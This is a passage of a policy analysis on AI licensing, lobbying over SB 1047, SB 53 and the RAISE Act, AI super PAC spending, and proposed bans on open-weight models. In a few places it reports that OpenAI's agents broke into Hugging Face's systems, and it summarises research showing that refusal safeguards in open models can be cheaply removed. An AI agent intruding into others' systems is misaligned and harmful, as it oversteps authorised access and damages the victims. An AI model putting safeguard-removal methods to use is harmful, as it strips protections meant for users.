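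The smallest developer loses the least money while waiting for a license but may be the least able to afford the wait. A large developer can keep selling its previous model, while a startup may have nothing to sell and would need about $1.25 million in extra cash to keep operating for three months.

The wait counts as a cost only if the developer would otherwise have released the model sooner. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023, although no law required it. A regulator who tested a model during such a period might add little delay. If all of a developer's rivals have to wait too, it should lose fewer sales, but its users still get the better model three months late.

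### Does licensing protect incumbents?

Europe's data-protection law, which hit small firms hardest, is the best evidence that licensing could burden small AI developers more than large ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that the law raised total production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%, so the average cost can be low even when the burden on small firms is heavy.

Startups describe a "compliance trap". PerceptIn, which tested self-driving vehicles in China, spent an unbudgeted $25,000 a month on simulations to win approval, according to the HKS Student Policy Review's *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization Maybe Holding Start-Ups Back*. *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023) argues that such costs could give technology giants an advantage. But PerceptIn had to design its own tests because China had no standard ones, so clearer regulation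 might have saved it money.

Frontier models are a different case because training them is so expensive. The Future Society estimated that a 10^26 FLOP model takes about €2 billion of investment. A newcomer that can raise that much won't be deterred by €1.4 million of compliance work. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee made a similar argument about the vetoed bill SB 1047. It called the bill's requirements "not onerous", partly because they covered only models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train.

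The current thresholds spare startups. The heavier duties in California and New York begin at $500 million of revenue, where a $1 million compliance cost is 0.2% of revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York originally planned to define large developers by their spending on computing power but switched to revenue. A lab that has raised billions of dollars but sold nothing would therefore escape the heavier duties, however capable its model. In Europe, the *SME Test AI Act* from Ireland's Department of Enterprise concluded that the AI Act would not affect most small firms, since its obligations apply only to high-risk uses. A startup that makes diagnostic software could still face those obligations.

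So the lighter laws probably do little to protect the largest AI companies from competition. Requiring approval in advance could protect them much more, mainly because newcomers would have to wait for it. The standard for approval matters too. The proposed California commission would certify companies according to "demonstrated best practices". If those are whatever the largest labs already do, newcomers would have to adopt the same practices before earning any revenue.

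AI may reduce the paperwork that licensing requires. The Institute for Law & AI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI will take over many compliance tasks. This would help startups most, though it would do less to shorten the wait for a regulator's decision.

### Losers who never apply for a licence

Firms that fine-tune models, or train an existing model further for a particular job, could legally count as developers. SB 53 counts the computation used for fine-tuning as well as for initial training, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). If a regulator also counted the computation earlier developers had used, a small firm could cross the 10^26 FLOP threshold by fine-tuning a large open model. It would still be exempt from the duties that apply only to companies with high revenue.

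*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes covering some models below the compute threshold if they are later fine-tuned with more than 15% of the compute originally used to train them. It argues that this would not burden individuals, small organisations or research centres. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its maximum speed, that much fine-tuning would cost about $3 million for a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which few academics could afford but a well-funded startup could.

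**Academic groups** rarely train anything large enough to need a licence. They would lose mainly if developers gave outside researchers less access to models to avoid legal trouble. They could also gain, because SB 53 provides for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the University of California might run. Mandatory outside testing would also create work for independent evaluators.

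**Customers of foreign developers** lose if those developers stay away. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so a foreign company can't avoid it by training abroad. In Europe, Google released its chatbot Bard about two months later than in most other countries in 2023, and Meta withheld some Llama models in 2024. Both cases mainly concerned data protection. A licence that cost little would give developers less reason to stay away.

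Small markets are the most likely to lose developers. If a licence costs $5 million a year, a developer that expects $3 billion of profit from a country will pay, but one that expects $3 million will stay out, and the country's users will have to buy a worse or more expensive substitute. The EU is a large enough market that a developer may find it cheaper to follow European rules everywhere than to maintain two versions of a model. Customers in other countries would then share the cost of rules that their own governments never passed.

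## How opponents changed licensing bills

Today's licensing duties are light partly because stricter versions failed. The best-documented failure is California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Legislators weakened it over the next six months, but Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed it that September.

### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 would have set safety rules for developers without requiring the state's approval to train or release a model, so it was not licensing in the strict sense. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, secure the model against theft, and be able to shut it down. Before release, they would have had to test whether the model could help someone cause a disaster, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack on public infrastructure, and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked their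 compliance every year. Firms that rented out enough computing power to train such a model would have had to identify their customers.

The final bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. As far as outsiders knew, no model on sale in mid-2024 had reached the compute threshold, so the companies were fighting mainly over models they hadn't built yet.

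### What opponents said they would lose

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz set up a website urging Californians to write to their legislators. Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, organised a letter from founders. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, Google opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, IBM opposed it outright, and Meta had "concerns". Every major AI company, including Anthropic, either lobbied against the bill or belonged to a trade group that did, although members don't always agree with their trade group.

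The neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it. In August, eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also publicly opposed it.

Most of the claims in this table come from The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*.

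| Opponent | Claimed loss | What the bill provided |
|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator and more than 130 founders | Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | Perjury charges for lying to the state about a model's design or tests |
| Advocates for startups | Compliance costs would cripple small firms | An exemption for models that cost $100 million or less to train |
| Meta | Developers would stop publishing open models for fear of liability | Some responsibility for what others did with modified copies |
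| Google and OpenAI | California would become a bad place to build AI, and engineers would leave | The same duties for any covered developer doing business in California, wherever it was based |

The jail claim was misleading, and Wiener called it "categorically false". The claim about leaving was weak too, since a developer that moved to Texas would still have had to comply if it wanted Californian customers. Wiener recalled that technology companies had predicted a similar exodus over California's 2018 privacy law, and it never came.

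Meta had a better case, because the bill would have made developers who published a model's weights consider what strangers might do with them. This could have hurt startups that relied on free models, even though the bill exempted them, but it is less clear how much. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Chinese models took the lead even though Newsom vetoed the bill.

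### Whom each amendment relieved

Wiener and his colleagues responded to many of these complaints.

| When (2024) | Change | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| June | Covered only models that cost over $100 million to train | Startups and universities |
| June | Limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls | Publishers of open models, especially Meta |
| After June | Expanded protection for whistleblowers | Employees of AI companies |
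| August | Dropped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state agency | Large developers |
| August | Removed the threat of perjury charges | Founders and executives |
| August | Required "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance" against disaster | Large developers |
| August | Exempted anyone who spends under $10 million fine-tuning a model | Startups that adapt open models |
| August | Barred most civil penalties before any harm occurs | Large developers |

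The agency would have reviewed developers' certificates, accredited auditors and issued guidance. Without it, the bill kept a small board to oversee the rules but left most enforcement to the state attorney general.

The limit on penalties probably mattered more. The original bill would have let the attorney general seek a fine from a developer that skipped its safety tests, even if nothing went wrong. Under the August amendments, the state would have had to wait for a disaster or an imminent threat. Suppose tests cost $1 million and skipping them creates a 1% chance of a disaster. The bill capped the fine for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for a $100 million model. The expected fine is then $100,000, too little to justify the tests without the added fear of lawsuits from victims or of the disaster itself.

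These changes are good evidence that the opposition mattered. Legislators cut back the clauses that companies attacked but strengthened the whistleblower protections, which The Markup says Meta, Microsoft and Google barely mentioned in their letters. The companies may have said little about those protections because attacking them would have looked bad.

Anthropic's influence is the easiest to trace. In July it offered to support the bill if legislators made several changes, including dropping the agency and narrowing the state's power to act before harm occurred. Wiener said he was open to dropping the agency, and the August amendments made both changes. Anthropic then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, although it wasn't certain.

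The August amendments weakened the bill considerably but won over only one large opponent. OpenAI announced its opposition a few days after the amendments, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI instead. Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator also kept objecting. These companies may have worried about the remaining duties, or feared the precedent more than the bill itself.

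### Why Newsom vetoed it

Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, and polls suggested that 77% of Californians supported it. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His message gave three main reasons:

- The bill covered only the largest models, so it could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller ones.
- It ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting, and so applied strict standards to basic functions.
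- It did not rest on enough evidence about how AI systems were developing.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, argued in his newsletter, thezvi, that the first reason couldn't be sincere, because Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a bill that covered more models. Weeks earlier, Newsom had worried that the bill would have a chilling effect on small developers. Mowshowitz suggested instead that Newsom feared for the industry, that lobbyists persuaded him, or that he was thinking of a run for president. The journalist Kelsey Piper blamed the lobbyists.

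Newsom's later record supports Mowshowitz on the first point. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which also applies only to models above 10^26 FLOP. If his main objection had been that the vetoed bill left out smaller models, he would have had the same reason to veto SB 53. SB 53 differed mostly in requiring much less of developers, so he probably objected mainly to the burden on the industry.

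That doesn't prove that lobbyists gave him the idea. At an AI symposium in May, four months before the veto, Newsom had already warned that California could put itself "in a perilous position" by over-regulating. He also noted in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state. A governor with that much tax revenue at stake might protect the industry without prompting. The lobbying may have affected how much danger he saw in this bill, but the public record doesn't show whether it did.

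### What survived in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53, which Wiener also wrote, kept SB 1047's safety plans, whistleblower protections and public computing cluster. It dropped the shutdown requirement, the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and the identity checks on customers who rent computing power. It also capped fines at $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a first violation could have cost a developer up to $10 million for a $100 million model and up to $100 million for a $1 billion model.

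Legislators weakened SB 53 further before passing it in September 2025. The final version dropped the independent audits that earlier drafts would eventually have required, and it limited the heavier duties to developers with high revenue.

More of the companies accepted the bill this time. Anthropic endorsed it shortly before the final vote. After Newsom signed it, Meta called it a positive step, and OpenAI welcomed it as a path towards consistency with federal rules. Andreessen Horowitz still objected to states regulating AI development at all.

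New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. Its sponsors removed audit requirements and whistleblower protections before the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated further changes before signing it that December. She removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum fines by 90%. She also brought much of the text into line with California's law, so developers would not have to follow two very different sets of rules. The final law kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and created a state office to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for it.

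The duties removed from these bills would all have let the state, a court or an auditor overrule a developer's judgment about whether a model was safe. The remaining duties mostly require developers to describe their own judgment and report when something goes wrong. Companies that already published safety plans had little to lose from these requirements, which helps explain why they stopped objecting.

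### Europe postponed its high-risk rules

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French developer Mistral, asked the EU to suspend parts of its AI Act for two years. The European Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and the member states backed a delay in 2026.

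The companies asked for a two-year delay and got between 16 and 24 months, but their request may not be the reason. Another explanation is that the bodies writing the technical standards were badly behind schedule, which left firms with no standards to follow. The Commission's proposal supports this explanation, because it tied the start of the duties to the standards being ready. The Trump administration was also pressing Europe to loosen its technology rules.

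The delay mainly helped firms that make or use high-risk systems. Frontier developers gained less because their duties as makers of general-purpose models had begun in August 2025, and the Commission did not propose to postpone those.

### Attempts to override the states

Companies that lose in a state legislature can ask Congress to override state law, which is called preemption. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. State officials of both parties had objected to it, along with child safety campaigners and musicians who feared imitation by AI. These groups stood to lose from preemption, and they were far better organised than the people who might benefit from a law on catastrophic risk.

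President Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws his administration disliked. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect the following month.

A more serious attempt came in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. The largest developers would accept audits twice a year, and in exchange states would lose the power to regulate AI development for three years. By then Illinois had also passed a bill on frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*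 (2026) reports that labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected to the draft within days. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. The new version would override less state law and tighten the audit rules, according to a statement on Capitol Releases, a site that collects press releases. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the new bill. ARI, which campaigns for AI safety rules, called it an improvement but still objected that it would override some state law and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Opponents who favored regulation won these changes by threatening to withhold the Democratic votes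 the bill would need.

Scott Peters, one of the eight members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said in 2024 that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. He now supports a bill to do that, the FRONTIER Act. In another statement on Capitol Releases, he praised its uniform standards over "a fifty-state patchwork".

### OpenAI asks for federal rules

OpenAI's position has moved further than any other large developer's. In August 2026, it called for California to strengthen SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On 9 September, it asked Congress for mandatory national rules and endorsed four more California bills, including one on independent safety assessments (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety requirements*). Its request to Congress included outside assessment, incident reporting and mandatory evaluations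 before a model's release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Six days later, it backed parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* calls this OpenAI's first support for a federal requirement that outsiders assess developers' work.

OpenAI may have supported the FRONTIER Act partly because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, so it could expect regulation of some kind and had an interest in shaping it. National rules could also replace the state laws it has to follow now. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, points out that OpenAI was promoting state laws while its president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund a political group that wants Congress to override them. But the FRONTIER Act's audits go beyond anything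 in SB 53, and OpenAI would have to undergo them. Its support for the act is therefore better evidence of a real change than its welcome for SB 53 was.

OpenAI's change of mind did not produce a law. Eleven AI bills had cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). No federal law requiring audits or safety tests of frontier models is known to have passed by early December. A June executive order created a voluntary system for assessing national security risks and ruled out mandatory licensing before release (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). OpenAI was asking for something close to what the president had just ruled out. This suggests that opposition from frontier developers was not the only obstacle to federal rules.

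### The super PACs

The fight over licensing moved into elections in August 2025, when investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules. It started with about $100 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

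Its main opponent is Public First, the pro-regulation group that Anthropic supports. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic donated to a linked nonprofit that can't spend the money on elections. But Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, who was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat in New York City.

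| Race | AI super PAC spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th, House | Leading the Future: about $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz; Public First: about $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
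| Montana 1st, House | Leading the Future: about $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint conceded |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: about $274,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

By Sledge's slightly lower count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on the Bores race, or 42% of their primary spending. They mostly avoided close contests after that. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

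#### Did the money change votes?

It is hard to find a race where AI money clearly changed the result. Bores lost, but Public First spent almost twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him, and other groups brought the total to more than $40 million. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Even if the attacks caused Bores's defeat, they may not have changed how the district's representative will vote on AI.

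In South Carolina the money may have backfired. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four percentage points. The candidate with more AI money also lost in Florida, where that money came from the side that wants stronger rules. But Democrats won both houses of Congress that year, and most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, so these defeats had more to do with party than with AI. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

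A super PAC can also influence legislators without spending anything on their races. Leading the Future copied this approach from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Backing likely winners produces an impressive record, and White argues that much of the crypto groups' leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them.

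The threat works best at discouraging a bill's first few sponsors, because the group making it can afford to attack only so many legislators. Leading the Future's original $100 million would have paid for about 12 campaigns the size of the one against Bores. The group could have attacked every sponsor of a strict licensing bill if three House members had sponsored it, but if 200 had, each would have had about a 6% chance of facing such a campaign.

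The legislative record gives mixed evidence of such fear. Hochul weakened the RAISE Act in December 2025, four months after Leading the Future launched and a few weeks after it named Bores as its first target. She might have been avoiding a fight with the group, but companies were also lobbying her directly, and she had California's lighter law to copy. In July 2026, the month after Bores lost, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill with stronger audit provisions than their draft, a sign that his defeat had not scared Congress away from AI rules. The Hugging Face attack that month may have worried legislators more than any super PAC did.

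Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The article also describes Sledge's finding that Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules. The group may have done this because voters' dislike of AI had made its name a liability for the candidates it supported.

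None of this rules out the possibility that fear of opponents kept legislators from introducing some bills. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns like the one against Bores. If legislators now fear the group less, more of them should be willing to sponsor audit or licensing bills in 2027.

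## Open-weight bans: who depends on open models and how they fought back

Laws like SB 53 impose duties on developers but not on their customers. A ban on open-weight models could affect customers too, because a company that had built a product on a banned model would have to replace that model. When the Trump administration considered restrictions on Chinese models in July 2026, American companies organised against them within a week.

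### Three kinds of ban

An open-weight ban could take at least three forms. A ban by country of origin would stop Americans from using Chinese models, however weak or harmless. A capability ban would forbid developers to publish the weights of any model above a set capability level, perhaps based on tests of hacking skill. The mildest version would leave the weights available but keep them out of government systems, or make cloud companies check who is running them.

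| Group | Ban on Chinese models | Ban above a capability level | Limits on government use or hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startups | Must replace any Chinese model they use | Keep small models but get no new powerful ones | Must switch models for government work |
| Universities | Lose many of the models they study | Fall behind the frontier | Lose little |
| Security teams | Lose some of their strongest tools | Lose the most | Must prove to a host who they are |
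| Hosts of open models | Must offer other open models | Lose their best future products | Pay for checks on customers |
| Chip makers | Lose if people use less AI | Lose if people use less AI | Lose little |
| Moonshot and Alibaba | Lose American users | Must keep their best models closed, if China joins | Lose government contractors as users |
| Meta and Mistral | Gain customers | Lose the option of publishing their best models | Could gain government customers |

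Sellers of closed models, such as Anthropic, would gain customers from either of the stricter bans.

Moonshot and Alibaba would lose less money in America than the popularity of their models suggests. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Yet neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer anything, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). American companies that charge to run open models, such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, probably have more American revenue to lose.

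Closed models need chips too, so Nvidia would lose from an open-weight ban only if higher prices made people use less AI, or if they moved to models that run on another company's chips, such as Google's. Jensen Huang argues that cheap models spread the use of AI and so increase demand for chips, as 华侨网's *美國近200家初創企業聯名上書特朗普* (2026) reports.

### What the $24.8 billion figure measures

American Action Forum's $24.8 billion figure comes from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, a 2025 paper by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue. They combined test scores with prices and usage on OpenRouter, a platform through which developers buy access to many companies' models. Open models averaged 89.6% of the performance of closed ones. Customers still used closed models for about 80% of the work, even though these cost six times as much.

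Nagle and Yue then looked for work that customers gave to a closed model even though an open one was cheaper and at least as good. Moving that work to the open model would cut average prices by more than 70%. They applied that saving to the whole market to get the $24.8 billion. Some of those customers may have had good reasons to pay more, such as a security review or a long contract, which would make the true saving smaller.

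That saving is a poor guide to what a ban would cost people already using open models, because users had not yet taken it. Nagle and Yue's shares allow a rough estimate of that cost. Suppose users run 100 units of work, 80 on closed models at $6 each and 20 on open models at $1 each, for a total of $500. If a ban moved all the open work to closed models, the total would rise to $600. Users would pay up to $200 million more for every $1 billion they had been spending.

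By 2026 the share was larger. Chinese models alone had handled more than 30% of American companies' OpenRouter usage every week since early February, and 46% at the peak, according to Huxiu's *美国科技行业联名反对封禁中国开放权重模型，称其已成基础设施* (2026). 华侨网, also citing OpenRouter, gives nearly 60%. If Chinese models did 46% of the work and closed models did the rest, the same market would spend $370 before a ban and up to $600 after it, or 62% more. But OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around for cheap models, so its customers would lose more than most.

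OpenRouter's data also leave out companies like Airbnb that run models on servers they control. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository over a year, but downloads are a poor substitute for usage data because each one may be a five-minute test or the basis of a whole product. DoorDash told Congress that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families and spent at least $5,000 running each one. Its total spending was therefore at least $125,000, but could have been far higher.

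Nobody has published all the information needed to estimate the cost of a ban. Researchers would need to know how much work runs on the banned models, including on private servers, what each user would switch to, how much switching would cost, and the value of the projects that users would abandon.

### One startup's replacement cost

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. In July 2026, Sina's *近200家美国公司跪求特朗普* (2026) put its price at a fifth of that of Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.8, without citing a price list. At that ratio, a hypothetical startup that spends $200,000 a year on GLM-5.2 through an American host would pay $1 million a year for the same amount of text from Claude Opus 4.8.

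Switching also takes engineers' time. DoorDash thought that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. If two engineers who each cost $200,000 a year need three months, switching costs the startup $100,000. The table also assumes that an American open model would cost twice as much as GLM-5.2 and that a tenth of the startup's work is for the government.

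| Rule | What the startup does | Extra model cost per year | Switching cost | First-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese models | Moves to an American open model | $200,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Ban on Chinese models | Moves to a closed model | $800,000 | $100,000 | $900,000 |
| Ban on publishing new models above a capability level | Keeps its current copy | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Ban on Chinese models in government work | Moves a tenth of its work to a closed model | $80,000 | $100,000 | $180,000 |

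The first two rows differ by $600,000, so the cost of banning Chinese models depends heavily on whether a good American open model exists. The best American one placed tenth, behind six Chinese models, in the ranking used by House of Representatives investigators. The capability ban costs nothing at first, but the loss grows as foreign rivals adopt better open models.

Comparing models by price per word can exaggerate the difference in their costs. If the closed model needed half as much text to finish a task, its annual cost would be $500,000, and the first-year loss in the second row would fall from $900,000 to $400,000.

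Suhail Doshi, founder of the AI company Particle, said that a ban would kill hundreds of companies at once. The effect on a startup would depend on its revenue. If switching to a closed model raised annual model costs from $200,000 to $1 million, a startup earning $2 million a year would see those costs rise from 10% of revenue to 50%, which few startups could survive without raising prices. For a startup earning $10 million, they would rise from 2% to 10%. Doshi's claim could be right, but testing it would require knowing how much startups spend on models relative to their revenue.

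Price comparisons also leave out the value of a model that nobody else can switch off. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to its closed models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Fable 5 returned on 1 July. A company with no backup that earned $5 million a year from a product built on Fable 5 would have lost about $260,000 in revenue over those 19 days.

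### What developers gain by publishing

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to measure why firms publish models that are expensive to train. They studied 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team, released or in use between July 2023 and October 2025. They used data from the repository Hugging Face to count how many developers built on each model every month. They also scored each model's openness from 0 to 1 by averaging its marks for weights, licence, training data, design, fine-tuning and the freedom to run it anywhere.

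Their model assumes that a firm opens up until the cost of a little more openness equals the benefit:

marginal cost = short-run gain + long-run gain

The cost is mainly that rivals can copy more. The short-run gain comes from extra users now, who may buy related services such as cloud hosting. The long-run gain comes from what the firm learns from those users and puts into its next model. Jamison and Yu estimate the next model's quality, on a scale of 0 to 1, roughly as

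next quality = 0.51 × current quality + 0.0005 × developers building on the model + an effect of the new model's size

An additional 100 developers would improve the next model by about 0.05. The average model in this part of the data had only 24 developers, enough to improve the next model by about 0.012.

Short-run gains covered less than half of the cost of openness, and long-run gains covered most of the rest. Of the four developers tested separately, only Qwen had a short-run gain statistically distinguishable from zero. A ban would therefore reduce most open developers' immediate sales only slightly and do more harm to the quality of their later models. If only the United States banned Chinese models, Qwen would still learn from developers outside the United States.

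The study also found that openness attracts fewer extra users as models get better, and that it starts to deter users above a quality score of about 0.43 (the best model in the data scored 0.575). Jamison and Yu suggest that large models are too expensive for most users to run themselves. If that is right, developers may close their best models without any ban. Some Chinese developers now make large commercial users negotiate separate licences, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Estimates of the loss from a ban would be too high if they assumed that free access would otherwise last forever.

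These estimates are fragile. Jamison and Yu calculated the cost of openness by assuming that each new user is worth 2.5 units to the developer, but when they used that cost to estimate the value of a new user, they got 0.03. Repeating the calculation with the new value produced unstable results. More importantly for judging a ban, every model in the data already had public weights. The study compares stricter and looser ways of publishing, so it can't show directly what a developer would lose if it could not publish at all.

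### Researchers and security teams

Safety researchers need weights because a company's online service usually shows them only a model's answers. With the weights, they can record the model's internal activity and alter that activity to see the effect. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) compared the internal activity of 13 open models on harmful and harmless requests, and found in each model a single pattern that largely controlled whether it refused. Removing the pattern made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

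Chinese developers had made six of the 13 models, so a ban by country of origin with no research exemption would have ruled out nearly half of the experiment. A capability ban aimed at the frontier would have allowed all of it, but would do more damage to research on behaviour that only the strongest models show. Developers could let selected academics study the internals of closed models, but the developers would then choose who checks their work. The same study also describes a cheap way to remove safeguards, which is one reason people worry about open weights.

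Security teams can need open models, as Hugging Face found when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Huxiu reports that its staff first asked closed American models to help analyse the attack. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, so the team used GLM-5.2, an open model. A capability ban would hit such teams hardest, since they need tools about as strong as the attackers'. Closed developers could reduce that loss by approving trusted defenders in advance.

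### The startups' letter

Moonshot announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights on 27 July. K3 performed nearly as well as the best American models at a much lower price. On 22 July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, which means training K3 on Fable 5's answers (Fox Business, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened to sanction Moonshot or add it to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, if an investigation found theft.

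Several researchers doubted the accusation because Fable 5 had been back on sale for only about two weeks when K3 appeared. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI said distillation alone could not have produced such a model in that time. Moonshot might still have used distillation for part of the training, in which case some of what K3's users save comes at Anthropic's expense.

Also on 22 July, the newly formed Little Tech Association sent the administration a letter from 179 founders and companies, including Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) calls this the first time Silicon Valley's small companies had organised against its giants. The signatories wanted American open models and continued access to foreign ones, according to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight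 AI*. They argued that a ban would act as a tax on intelligence that their foreign competitors wouldn't face.

The startups were mostly defending ordinary commercial use, and they accepted some limits. According to Sina's translation of their letter, they supported stricter rules when government, national security or critical infrastructure systems use models developed or controlled by a foreign adversary's companies. They also accepted customer checks and activity logs at companies that host the largest models.

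#### Two statistics that grew

The letter cites a survey of Y Combinator founders in which nearly half of the companies used open-weight models for most of the workload in their finished products. Most of them used American hosts or their own hardware. The signatories gave no sample size or date, and didn't say how many of the models were Chinese. Huxiu nevertheless reports that nearly half of the surveyed startups' products ran on Chinese models.

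The other statistic comes from Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, who estimated that 80% of the startups pitching to his firm with open-source models had built on Chinese ones. His estimate left out startups that used only closed models. A week after the startups' letter, Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the commerce secretary that nearly 80% of all American startups build applications on Chinese models, citing "one report".

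Combining the two original claims gives a lower figure. If nearly half of startups rely mainly on open models and 80% of those models are Chinese, just under 40% of startups rely mainly on Chinese models. Even this estimate combines figures from two different groups of startups, and founders who depend on open models may have been more willing to answer the survey. Large numbers helped opponents of a ban show how much it would hurt and helped critics of China show how dependent America had become.

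### The letter from Nvidia and Microsoft

Two days later, 25 larger companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir and Hugging Face, published their own letter. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to deal with unlawful copying through targeted laws. They did not mention China or Moonshot (Fortune, 2026).

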